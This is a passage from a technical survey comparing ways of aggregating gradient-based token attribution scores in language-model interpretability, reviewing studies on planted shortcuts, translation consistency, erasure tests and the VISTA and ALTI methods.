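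A score's units matter when comparing models of different widths. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 239 language models, with between 0.07 and 72 billion parameters, by its attributions on the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For each answer option, a token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient of the option's log-probability, so every score is in units of log-probability whatever the model's width. Wang and colleagues chose this method, gradient times input, because it needs little compute and because its form allowed them to prove that similar parameters give similar descriptions. Some of their analyses use cosine distance, which ignores a model's overall scale, but their classifier for related models uses differences between the descriptions, where scale can matter.

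Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, also use a dot product but derive it differently. A language model computes the logit of a candidate next token as the dot product of its final internal vector with a vector for that candidate. Their method propagates the candidate's vector backwards through the network, using activations saved from the forward pass and linear approximations of the nonlinear steps. This produces a separate version of the vector for each input position, and the score of the token at that position is the dot product of this version with the token's embedding. The score keeps the sign of each dimension's contribution because the logit is itself a signed sum over dimensions.

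Even so, the scores don't add up exactly to the logit, because Jantsch and colleagues chose an approximation of the attention weights that is more stable but breaks completeness. A signed sum is complete only if the attributions are. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the total and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the raw gradient.

Jantsch and colleagues tested which tokens mattered by replacing embeddings with zeros. On reading-comprehension questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method scored 74.8 and gradient times input scored 29.2. If gradient times input has its usual meaning here, both methods score tokens with dot products, so the difference must come from the vectors they use.

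### Combining the pieces of a word

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, researchers face a similar choice about how to combine the pieces' scores, and they use at least three rules. *More Than Words* (2021) averages the scores before showing highlighted text to human annotators, and gives the example of "ailments", which its tokenizer splits into "ai", "##lm" and "##ents". *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) and *Learning to Explain* (2026) take the maximum. Wang and colleagues add the scores.

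Suppose the three pieces of "ailments" have signed scores of 4, −3 and 1, and "pain" is a single token with a score of 3.

| Rule for the pieces | "ailments" | "pain" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 3 | "pain" |
| Mean | 0.67 | 3 | "pain" |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | "ailments" |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 3 | "ailments" |

Only summing the scores of a word's pieces keeps the sentence's total unchanged. The mean lowers a word's score when some of its pieces add nothing, so scores of 6, 0 and 0 become 2. The maximum avoids this, but with signed scores it is the most positive value, so a word with scores of −5 and 1 gets 1 even though it counts strongly against the prediction.

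Adding the absolute sums of a word's pieces gives split words an advantage. A word of three pieces has three times as many attributions as a word of one, so noise alone makes its absolute sum three times as large, but increases the typical size of its signed sum only by a factor of √3. Since split words are mostly rare, ranking words by absolute sum may favour rare words regardless of their effect.

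Comparing models with different tokenizers is also difficult because they split the same text into different tokens. Wang and colleagues divide each token's score equally among its characters, then add up the characters' scores for each word. If a token lies within one word, its whole score goes to that word, just as it would if the token scores were added directly. They assign each space's share to the preceding word so that no attribution is lost. They warn that the procedure may lose information about the pieces of a word and may not suit code or languages that don't separate words with spaces.

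*DePass* (2025) shows "Catalonia" split into the tokens "Catal" and "onia", and suggests that a high score on one token may mark what triggers the model's memory of the whole word. A single score for the word hides this, so it makes sense to keep the token scores as well.

### Turning scores into shares

Researchers often divide each token's score by the total for the sentence, so that the scores add up to 1. This works for scores that cannot be negative, but signed scores can produce shares that are negative or above 100 per cent. In the four-token model, the signed sums of 0, 4, −4 and 3.5 add up to 3.5. Dividing by this total gives B a share of 114 per cent, C a share of −114 per cent and D a share of 100 per cent. If the total were close to zero, the shares would be even larger in magnitude.

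Modarressi and colleagues use shares to decide which tokens a BERT model can stop processing. Small networks inside the model learn to predict each token's share, because computing gradients while the model is in use would be too slow. With n tokens, an equal share is 1/n, and the model drops tokens whose predicted share is below a threshold of at most 1/n. It always keeps the special token that the final classifier uses.

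Applying the strictest possible threshold, 25 per cent, to the four-token model shows how much depends on the aggregation:

| Score | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Share of D | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sum | 47% | 19% | 19% | 16% | A |
| Euclidean norm | 40% | 16% | 16% | 28% | A, D |
| Absolute value of the signed sum | 0% | 35% | 35% | 30% | B, C, D |

The absolute sum keeps only A, the one token that has no effect on the output, whereas the absolute value of the signed sum keeps only the three tokens that affect it.

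Shares also depend on details that don't affect the ranking, such as whether the norm is squared. The score that Sushil and colleagues call an L2 norm is the sum of squared derivatives, without the square root. Two tokens with Euclidean norms of 3 and 4 have shares of 43 and 57 per cent, but their squared norms of 9 and 16 give shares of 36 and 64 per cent. A token could therefore pass a fixed threshold under one definition and fail it under the other.

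### Averaging over occurrences

Estimating how a word generally affects a model's predictions requires combining its scores from many texts. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) reports averages of these scores both with and without their signs. It studies a BERT model that takes a transcript of someone describing the Cookie Theft picture, a kitchen scene, and predicts whether the speaker has dementia. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained the model with five random seeds and applied integrated gradients to 48 test transcripts. A positive score supports a prediction of dementia.

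For a word w that occurs N times with scores a₁(w) to a_N(w), they computed

$$\bar a(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i(w),\qquad \overline{|a|}(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i(w)|$$

The absolute value here applies to the score of a whole occurrence. Those scores can be negative, so the step that combined the embedding dimensions must have kept the signs.

Dividing the size of the signed mean by the absolute mean shows how consistently a word points in one direction. The result is 1 if it always does. Some of the words with the most extreme signed means are:

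| Word | Occurrences over five seeds | Mean signed score | Mean absolute score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 60 | −0.518 | 0.578 | 0.90 |
| reach | 55 | 0.254 | 0.337 | 0.75 |
| lid | 40 | −0.140 | 0.146 | 0.96 |
| cookies | 150 | 0.113 | 0.298 | 0.38 |
| uh | 635 | −0.078 | 0.117 | 0.66 |

"Lid" almost always counted against dementia, while "cookies" sometimes counted for it and sometimes against it. Among the ten words with the highest positive means, "cookies" ranks fifth by signed mean and second by absolute mean.

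The noise calculation applies here too, with occurrences in place of dimensions: if a word's scores were independent noise, its consistency would be around 1/√N. The 150 scores for "cookies" come from 30 places in the transcripts, each scored with five seeds. Counting only the places gives an expected value of 0.18, below the observed 0.38. However, the words in the table were chosen for their extreme means, which makes high values more likely. The signed mean for "cookies" also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.191, larger than the mean. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde checked one seed with Partition SHAP, which masks parts of the text and measures the effect on the output, "cookies" counted slightly against dementia. Only 11 of the 20 words they compared had the same direction under both methods.

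Most words' effects had no clear direction. Across the 163 words that occurred often enough to include, the median signed mean was 0.000 and the median absolute mean was 0.054. Reporting only the absolute means would have made these words look influential without showing that their effects went in both directions.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde then masked the highest-ranked tokens in each transcript and measured the change in the predicted probability of dementia. For a standard BERT classifier that they trained for comparison, masking the top 20 per cent by positive score lowered the probability by 0.014 on average, which is well within the variation between seeds. Masking the top 20 per cent by absolute score raised it by 0.132. For the dementia model, the corresponding changes were a drop of 0.006 and a rise of 0.094. They explain that many of the tokens with the largest absolute scores were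 evidence against dementia, so masking them raised the predicted probability.

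## What experiments comparing the aggregations found

### How researchers test token scores

Experiments that compare aggregations need a substitute for the right answer, because nobody can look up which tokens a trained model relied on. Researchers have used four substitutes, and an aggregation can do well on one and badly on another.

The most common substitute is the effect of erasing tokens. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's prediction when one masks or deletes the highest-scoring tokens. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those tokens, so a lower value is better.

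Comprehensiveness is highest when a ranking puts the tokens that support the prediction first and those that count against it last. In the four-token model, the signed sum ranks B first and D second, and removing them takes the output from 3.5 to −0.5 and then to −4. The absolute sum ranks A first, and removing A changes nothing. Signed scores should therefore do better on erasure tests, if the signs are correct. The usual objection to these tests is that a text with gaps is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the input is strange rather than because an important token is missing.

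Researchers can also plant a shortcut by training a model on data in which an artificial token gives away the label. They then check whether that token ranks first. In this test they know which token should rank first, but only for very simple reasoning and only for tokens that decide the label.

Other studies measure plausibility by comparing the scores with words that people have highlighted. They usually report average precision, which is calculated by going down the ranking, noting at each highlighted word what share of the words so far are highlighted, and averaging these shares. Highlights are yes-or-no labels with no sign, but a highlighted word with a strongly negative score falls to the bottom of the ranking and lowers average precision more than one with a score of zero. Average precision therefore favours aggregations that ignore signs.

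The fourth substitute is consistency. If a model reads the same sentence in two languages, corresponding words should get similar scores. Both sentences are natural text, so this test avoids the problem with erasure. But a method can be consistent by giving each word a fixed score, regardless of what the model predicts.

### Planted shortcuts in LSTM and BERT models

Bastings and colleagues ran the most direct test of the absolute sum, using three datasets. SST2 consists of short film-review passages averaging 20 tokens, and IMDB of full reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. Into copies of some texts they inserted artificial tokens that did not occur in the original data, and set the label according to one of three rules:

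- Single token: the token #0 or #1 decides the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 decides the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: #0 and #1 are both present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

These extra texts made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the rules that need two tokens, the researchers also put a single special token into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that the special tokens sometimes occurred where they did not predict the label.

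They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts whose labels depended only on the shortcut, every model trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50 per cent accurate, which is chance. The models trained on the mixed data must therefore have used the shortcut tokens.

Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other rules. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens, so its best possible value is k.

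For the raw gradient, Bastings and colleagues tested the absolute sum, the Euclidean norm and the signed mean, each computed from the logit and from the probability. The choice between logit and probability should make no difference here. With p as the probability and f as the logit, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x(t,k)}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x(t,k)}$$

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every token, so it can't change a ranking. The two versions of each norm scored the same. For BERT's signed mean, the two versions differed by up to 0.04, presumably because of numerical error.

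The table gives precision at k. The dot product is gradient times input, and BERT's signed mean is the version for logits.

| Dataset and shortcut | LSTM, absolute sum | LSTM, Euclidean norm | LSTM, signed mean | LSTM, dot product | BERT, absolute sum and Euclidean norm | BERT, signed mean | BERT, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
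| SST2, token in context | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
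| Toxicity, token in context | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

For BERT, the absolute sum and the Euclidean norm tie in all nine rows, each with the best possible mean rank after rounding to whole numbers. Bastings and colleagues recommend the Euclidean norm of the gradient for finding simple shortcuts in BERT, but their results support the absolute sum equally well. This tie is expected if the ratio between the two norms hardly varies from token to token.

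The two norms also nearly tied for the LSTM, except on the single-token shortcut in Toxicity, where precision was 0.37 for the Euclidean norm, 0.29 for the absolute sum and 0.59 for the signed mean. But the mean rank was 2 for both norms and 6 for the signed mean, so when the norms missed the top, it was often by only about one place. On the two-token shortcuts, a precision of about 0.5 means that the norms typically found only one of the two tokens.

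The dot product does better than the absolute sum on the LSTM but worse on BERT. Averaged over the nine rows, its precision is 0.82 on the LSTM, compared with 0.60 for the absolute sum, and 0.44 on BERT, compared with 0.98. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the layers, may make its gradients less noisy. That could explain why the norms do well on BERT, but not why the dot product does so badly there.

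The mean ranks suggest that signed scores failed to put the shortcut token first when its score was large and negative. The researchers ranked signed scores from the most positive down, which places such a token at the bottom. In the IMDB reviews with a single-token shortcut, BERT's dot product put the token first 59 per cent of the time, yet its mean rank was 106, so its average rank in the other 41 per cent must have been about 257. A random order gave a mean rank of 120 for the LSTM, so these reviews have roughly 240 tokens, or somewhat more once BERT's tokenizer has split the rarer words. The shortcut token was therefore apparently either at the top or near the very bottom. The signed mean put the token first 41 per cent of the time with a mean rank of 132, which by the same arithmetic gives an average rank of about 223 in the remaining reviews.

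So BERT's dot products for the shortcut token seem to have been large, but often with the wrong sign. If so, ranking tokens by the absolute value of the dot product would have found the shortcut token far more often. Bastings and colleagues didn't test that score, so their BERT results don't show whether it is better to take absolute values before or after summing across dimensions.

The baseline also matters. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline did no better than gradient times input on BERT. Using the mask token's embedding as the baseline raised precision on the single token in IMDB from 0.59 to 0.99, but average precision over the nine rows was only 0.65, far below that of the norms.

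All these figures come from one trained model and one run per setting. Bastings and colleagues warn that a method's success on one architecture or shortcut may not carry over to another, and the results in their table support this. They also think the signed mean explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in SST2 with an accuracy of only 12 to 13 per cent.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, followed the recommendation and used the Euclidean norm to study a naturally occurring shortcut. At least 12 per cent of IMDB reviews contain a rating, such as "3 out of 10", that gives away the label. They took 2,500 reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 of them with such a rating, and grouped them by their highest-scoring words. In one of the five groups, 98 per cent of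 the reviews had ratings, and this group contained half of all the reviews with ratings. Most of the other reviews with ratings had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring words. Integrated gradients did poorly on the same task. Ebert and colleagues did not try the absolute sum.

### Agreement across translations

Zaman and Belinkov tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on XNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in 15 languages for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. They trained each model three times on English data, then scored the words in English pairs and in their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

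A separate program matched the words. If "8pm" corresponds to "20 Uhr" in the German version, the sum of the scores of "20" and "Uhr" is compared with the score of "8pm". The two lists of scores are compared using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the scores. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The experiments used the mean and the Euclidean norm to combine the dimensions. For Saliency, the mean is in effect the sum of absolute values. In the table, the output being explained is the score of the predicted class. The highlights come from a related experiment with English BERT models on e-SNLI, a dataset in which people marked the words that justify the label.

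| Method | Translations, mean / norm | Highlights, mean / norm | Comprehensiveness, mean / norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.0588 / 0.7202 | 0.395 / 0.651 | 0.2945 / 0.3146 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1878 / 0.6095 | 0.473 / 0.633 | 0.3043 / 0.3098 |
| Saliency | 0.5676 / 0.5664 | 0.653 / 0.653 | 0.3075 / 0.3158 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.0026 / 0.5664 | 0.413 / 0.653 | 0.2845 / 0.3158 |
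| The embedding alone | 0.5552 / 0.6965 | 0.230 / 0.437 | 0.2781 / 0.3111 |

For gradient times input, replacing the mean with the Euclidean norm raises the correlation across translations from near zero to the highest value in the table. For Saliency, the choice makes practically no difference, so the absolute sum and the Euclidean norm give nearly the same correlation here as well.

Comparing guided backpropagation with Saliency isolates the effect of taking absolute values. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient only where it passes through a ReLU, and mBERT and XLM-R use GELU, a smoother function, instead. It should therefore return the raw gradient, with its signs. The results are consistent with this, since the two methods have identical scores on every test when the Euclidean norm, which ignores signs, is used. Their means differ only because Saliency takes absolute values before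 averaging. This raises the correlation from 0.0026 to 0.5676 and the agreement with human highlights from 0.413 to 0.653, and improves comprehensiveness and sufficiency by much smaller amounts.

The absolute sum clearly does better than the signed mean of the raw gradient, but that is a weak baseline because there is little reason to expect it to identify important words. The mean of gradient times input is a stronger baseline, since it amounts to the dot product. Zaman and Belinkov didn't compute the absolute sum of the gradient-times-input products, although it would probably have scored close to their Euclidean norm.

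The translation test itself is also open to doubt. The scores in the last row of the table are computed from the embeddings without a gradient, so they stay the same whatever the model predicts. Yet the Euclidean norm of the embeddings reaches a correlation of 0.6965, which is higher than either version of Saliency or integrated gradients, and for mBERT it comes within 0.01 of gradient times input. A word and its translation often share properties, such as how common they are or whether they are grammatical words like "the". If the length of an embedding depends on such properties, the scores will agree across languages without reflecting anything about the prediction. Gradient times input may owe part of its high score to the embedding it multiplies by.

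When Zaman and Belinkov matched the words at random as a control, the correlations fell to nearly zero. This shows that the matching matters, but it doesn't rule out the problem, because random matching also removes any similarity between a word and its translation.

Occlusion gives another reason for caution. It replaces one word at a time with padding and records how the output changes, which is about as direct a measure of a word's effect as there is. It scores 0.1480. Zaman and Belinkov take this score as evidence that such methods are less faithful than gradients, and padding does produce unnatural text. Still, it is hard to accept a faithfulness test at face value when the length of an embedding scores higher on it than the measured effect of removing the word.

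Comparison with human highlights separates these scores better. The norm of the embedding gets only 0.437, far below the gradient norms at about 0.65. Erasure barely separates the methods. The norm of the embedding has a comprehensiveness of 0.3111, against 0.3158 for the best score in the table. Across all the methods, the standard deviation was 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for the translation test. Zaman and Belinkov attribute these small differences to noise from unnatural inputs.

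They also used the Euclidean norm of Saliency to create highlights for the English part of XNLI, then transferred the highlights to the other 14 languages and published them as a dataset. Later comparisons of aggregations that use these highlights will be biased towards the Euclidean norm, because it produced them, and so also towards the absolute sum.

### Three tasks and three architectures

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the mean with the Euclidean norm on a wider range of models. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT on e-SNLI, film reviews and sentiment-labelled tweets, five times each.

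The experiments measured five properties of the scores. The first is agreement with human highlights. The second is faithfulness, which the experiments tested by masking more and more of the top-scoring words. The third is how well the scores indicate the model's confidence. The last two are consistency between models that process a text similarly and between texts that a model processes similarly. The table gives the average of all five on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

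| Model and task | Gradient times input, mean | Gradient times input, norm | Saliency, mean | Saliency, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.364 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.432 | 0.676 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.307 | 0.754 | 0.707 | 0.696 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.576 | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.875 |
| CNN, film reviews | 0.662 | 0.759 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.613 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.631 |
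| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.432 | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.481 | 0.685 | 0.568 | 0.583 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.441 | 0.693 | 0.702 | 0.704 |

For gradient times input, the norm does better in all nine rows, usually by a wide margin. For Saliency, the two aggregations are close, with the norm slightly better in eight rows. On faithfulness alone they are practically equal, and every difference between them is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

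Atanasova and colleagues define Saliency as the gradient of the output and don't mention absolute values, but their BERT results imply that they used them. Guided backpropagation should again equal the signed gradient in BERT, and its mean agreed with the human highlights on e-SNLI at only 0.340. Saliency's mean would have scored about the same if the gradient had kept its signs, but it scored 0.614, close to the 0.615 of its norm. The "Saliency, mean" column is therefore most likely another absolute sum, labelled as a mean.

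Cancellation between positive and negative values explains the mean's poor results better than averaging does. The researchers suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words, while the Euclidean norm amplifies large values. But the mean absolute gradient averages just as many values and does nearly as well as the norm.

In the masking test, lower values are better, because performance should collapse once the important words are gone. For BERT on e-SNLI, the mean of gradient times input scored 57.0, about the same as a random order of the words (56.1). The norm scored 37.1, the mean absolute gradient 38.0 and the signed mean of the gradient, from guided backpropagation, 53.4. The researchers masked words in descending order of signed score, which should favour signed scores if their signs are right. The norms still did better, which is further evidence that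 BERT's gradients often have the wrong sign. On the film reviews, no aggregation helped, and BERT's norms and the random order all scored between 49 and 50.

The signed scores did well on one property, revealing the model's confidence. To test this, the researchers compared each word's score for the predicted class with its scores for the other classes, and tried to predict the confidence from the differences. With the CNN on e-SNLI, the average error was 0.110 for the mean of gradient times input, 0.137 for the mean absolute gradient and 0.140 for the gradient's Euclidean norm. Unlike a norm, the sum of the signed products can indicate how strongly the text favours one class.

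### Recovering the terms behind a label

Sushil and colleagues compared the signed sum, the Euclidean norm and the dot product on their synthetic medical notes, and the dot product performed best for LSTMs. They had written the labelling rule, so they could list the terms that determined each label: the infection, the signs of inflammation and any words that negate them. For a note with k such terms, they counted how many of the k tokens with the largest absolute scores were on the list.

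| Hidden units and embedding dimensions | Classification accuracy | Euclidean norm | Signed sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 95.5% | 23.7% | 21.5% | 35.4% |
| 50 and 100 | 92.0% | 38.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| 50 and 50 | 92.4% | 26.5% | 25.1% | 36.1% |

A sign of inflammation is on the list even though it counts against the label "non-septic". Because this comparison ranks tokens by absolute score, the dot product can still put that sign near the top. A ranking from most positive to most negative would put it near the bottom. This is the only one of the four comparisons where the dot product can do well by identifying tokens with large effects in either direction.

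The list is a less certain standard than a planted shortcut. In "no signs of infection", it includes "signs" and "of", although a network could need only "no" and "infection". Sushil and colleagues also found that their larger networks could be more accurate while agreeing less with the list. They suggest that these networks relied on tokens outside it, such as punctuation that marks where a negation ends. The percentages therefore depend both on whether the scores are faithful and on whether the network follows the rule in the expected way.

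### Why the studies disagree

The Euclidean norm performs better in some of these studies and the dot product in others, largely because the studies compare different things. A published score combines an attribution method, an aggregation and a way of ranking, and most of the comparisons change more than one of these.

| Comparison | Same attributions? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient: absolute sum and Euclidean norm | yes | close to a tie in Bastings and colleagues, Zaman and Belinkov and Atanasova and colleagues |
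| Raw gradient: absolute sum and signed mean | yes | absolute sum ahead, apart from an LSTM on Toxicity |
| Gradient times input: Euclidean norm and signed mean | yes | norm ahead in nearly every test |
| Norm of the raw gradient and dot product | no | norm ahead for BERT, mixed for LSTMs |
| Gradient times input: absolute sum and dot product | yes | not tested in any of the four studies |

The comparison missing from the last row would show directly what the absolute sum adds to gradient times input. Results for the Euclidean norm give indirect evidence, since the two norms usually rank tokens alike. But the studies that compared the norm of the products with their mean also ranked the means by signed value. When the norm does better, it may be because adding the dimensions cancelled something important, or because a large total ranked low because of its sign. Also testing the absolute value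 of the dot product would separate these explanations, because it removes the effect of sign but not the cancellation.

Results also depend on whether a test takes signs into account. Human highlights have no sign, which gives norms an advantage over signed scores. Planted shortcut tokens decide the label, so their sign is always the same and a norm loses nothing by ignoring it. The exception is Ding and Koehn's test with cues and attractors, in which some nouns count against the prediction. Signed scores did better than norms there once the gradients had been smoothed.

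For LSTMs, some of the disagreement between experiments remains even when they compare the same scores. The dot product beat the norm of the raw gradient on most of the planted shortcuts and on the medical notes. In Atanasova and colleagues' masking test, it did worse than the norm on all three tasks. On e-SNLI, for example, it scored 49.5 and the norm scored 38.3, where lower is better. The signs may be easier to get right for a planted token, which has one large effect, than for ordinary sentences, which contain many words with small effects in both directions. The networks and training data also differed, and nobody has run both tests on the same LSTM.

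### Tests on decoder language models

All of these results come from recurrent networks, convolutional networks or BERT-type models, which read a whole text and choose a label. The results may not hold for most current language models, which are much larger and are decoders, generating text one token at a time.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested nine sets of scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. These included the raw gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, a random baseline and their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. They ran the existing methods through the attribution library Inseq, mostly with its default settings. Each gradient method appears in only one version, so the experiment doesn't compare aggregations.

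Their criticism of Soft-NS, an existing sufficiency test, is still relevant to comparing aggregations. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise replaces its embedding with a vector of zeros. A method with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the text, which helps the model reproduce its original output. On IMDB with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS result of 0.132, while the raw gradient kept 21 and got 0.087. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison.

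Changing the aggregation would have the same side effect. When the scores in the four-token model are divided by the largest, the absolute sums become 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35, which keeps 2.15 tokens on average. The absolute values of the signed sums become 0, 1, 1 and 0.875, which keeps almost 2.9. One aggregation could therefore beat the other just because its scores are less uneven.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens. This preserves the ranking. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and measure the area under the curve. After the correction, random scores fell to last place in sufficiency on both models, averaged over five datasets. The raw gradient and gradient times input scored almost the same, with 0.500 and 0.504 for Llama and 0.467 each for Mistral. In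 the corresponding comprehensiveness test on Mistral, both scored slightly below random. Because each method was tested with only one aggregation, we can't tell how much these results depend on how the dimensions were combined.

Two other studies from 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of the absolute sum in a decoder, but like the first study, they don't isolate it. Yang and colleagues used absolute sums on Qwen and Llama models, but the alternative they tested also multiplied the gradient by the embedding. Jantsch and colleagues compared attribution methods on Llama without varying the aggregation.

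Such an experiment would not need much computation. Computing the gradients takes the most, and every aggregation can use the same gradients once they are stored for each dimension. Bastings and colleagues' planted-shortcut study took 35 hours in total on Google's TPU chips, including all the LIME and integrated-gradients runs. Repeating it on a small decoder with the absolute sum, the Euclidean norm, the dot product and its absolute value would fill the gap in the table and show whether BERT's unreliable signs also occur in newer models.

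## Absolute sums over representations instead of attributions

Some methods skip the attribution step and add up the absolute entries of a vector that the model already holds for the token:

$$s(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}|h(t,k)|$$

Here h can be the token's embedding, its hidden state (the vector for that token after some layer) or its value vector (what the token passes on to others through attention). Other methods remove a token and measure how much another vector changes. None of these methods requires a gradient or a choice of which output to explain. The drawback is that the same score applies to every prediction the model could make from that vector.

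### What the size of a vector leaves out

Suppose a later layer reads a two-dimensional hidden state only along the direction (1, 1), so it adds the two entries. The vector (1, 1) has an absolute sum of 2 and contributes 1 + 1 = 2. The vector (3, −3) has a larger absolute sum, 6, but contributes 3 − 3 = 0.

Restoring the signs doesn't fix this in general. The signed sum gives the right answer here only because the layer weights both entries by 1. If the weights were (1, −1) instead, (3, −3) would contribute 6 and (1, 1) would contribute 0, but the signed sums would still be 0 and 2. Gradient times input gets these weights from the gradient, but a representation alone doesn't contain them.

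The absolute sum of a representation does set a limit on influence. If a later layer reads h with weights w, then

$$\Bigl|\sum_k w_k h_k\Bigr|\ \le\ \max_k|w_k|\,\sum_k|h_k|$$

and some choice of weights always reaches the limit. The score is therefore a worst case over everything that might read the vector. That is useful to someone who doesn't know what the model will do next, and much less useful to someone who wants to explain what it just did.

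Treating the score as importance takes three further assumptions:

- A vector of zeros means that the token carries no information.
- A value of 1 means as much in one dimension as in another. As with the raw gradient, however, rescaling one dimension can change the sum without changing the model, and a few outlier dimensions can dominate it.
- Larger vectors have more influence later on.

### VISTA: scores from word vectors alone

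Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, score the tokens of a prompt without running a language model. They look up each token in GloVe, an older collection of word vectors in which a word has the same vector in every context, and add the 50-dimensional vectors to get a vector E for the whole prompt. Then they remove one token at a time. For a token with vector e, they compute

$$A=\frac{1-\cos(E,\,E-e)}{2},\qquad M=\frac{\bigl|\,\|E\|-\|E-e\|\,\bigr|}{\|E\|},\qquad D=\sum_{j=1}^{50}|e_j|\;g(\operatorname{sign}E_j,\operatorname{sign}e_j)$$

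and multiply the three. A measures the change in direction and M the change in length. D is an absolute sum with a bonus: the factor g is larger in dimensions where the token and the prompt have opposite signs. Ahmed and colleagues leave the values of g open. If g were always 1, D would be exactly the absolute sum of the token's embedding, and if it were 1 for matching signs and 2 for opposite ones, D would lie between one and two times that sum.

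They work dimension by dimension because, they argue, each GloVe dimension encodes a feature such as sentiment or abstractness. GloVe's training objective gives little reason to expect this. It depends only on dot products between vectors, so the vectors would fit the data equally well if they were all rotated together.

The formulas also conflict with one of the paper's aims. Ahmed and colleagues expect "not" to change the prompt's direction and length very little, and say that D ensures the word still gets appropriate weight. But the final score is a product, so low values of A and M pull it down whatever D is, which Ahmed and colleagues list as an advantage of multiplying.

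VISTA reports no experiments. Its evidence is one worked example, the sentence "The AI system processes natural language effectively", in which "AI" ranks first with 10.60 and "The" last with 0.0018. The formulas cannot have produced these numbers. For "AI", A is 0.89, which means that removing one word out of seven turns the prompt vector by 141 degrees. A word can cause a turn of more than 90 degrees only if it supplies more than 100 per cent of E, measured along E's direction, and the scores imply such a turn for five of the seven words. The shares of all seven words must add up to 1, since E is their sum, but the published scores imply a total of at least 6.7.

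The method later fits a statistical model to predict each token's rank from A, M, D and the token's position. The model is trained on the ranks from the original product, so it can learn to reproduce those ranks but not to correct any errors in them.

The larger problem is that VISTA computes its scores without a language model. Ahmed and colleagues present the scores as contributions to model predictions, but the explanation for a given prompt would be the same for every model, however well it answered. Because E is a plain sum, each word also gets the same score in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog" before the positional step. At best, VISTA shows which words stand out in an unordered collection of word vectors.

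### ALTI: distance to a layer's output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, use the L1 norm on vectors from the model itself, and they compare those vectors with something. An attention block produces an output vector y for each token. Once the attention weights are fixed, one can write y as a constant plus a sum of vectors, one from each input token. Call the vector from token j T_j. Earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues took the Euclidean norm of T_j as token j's contribution. Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI, uses the L1 distance between T_j and the output instead:

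$$d_j=\|y-T_j\|_1,\qquad c_j=\frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1-d_j)}{\sum_k\max(0,\ \|y\|_1-d_k)}$$

The closer T_j is to the output, the larger its contribution. If T_j is further from the output than the zero vector is, its contribution is zero. This produces a matrix of contributions for each layer. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers traces the contributions back to the input tokens.

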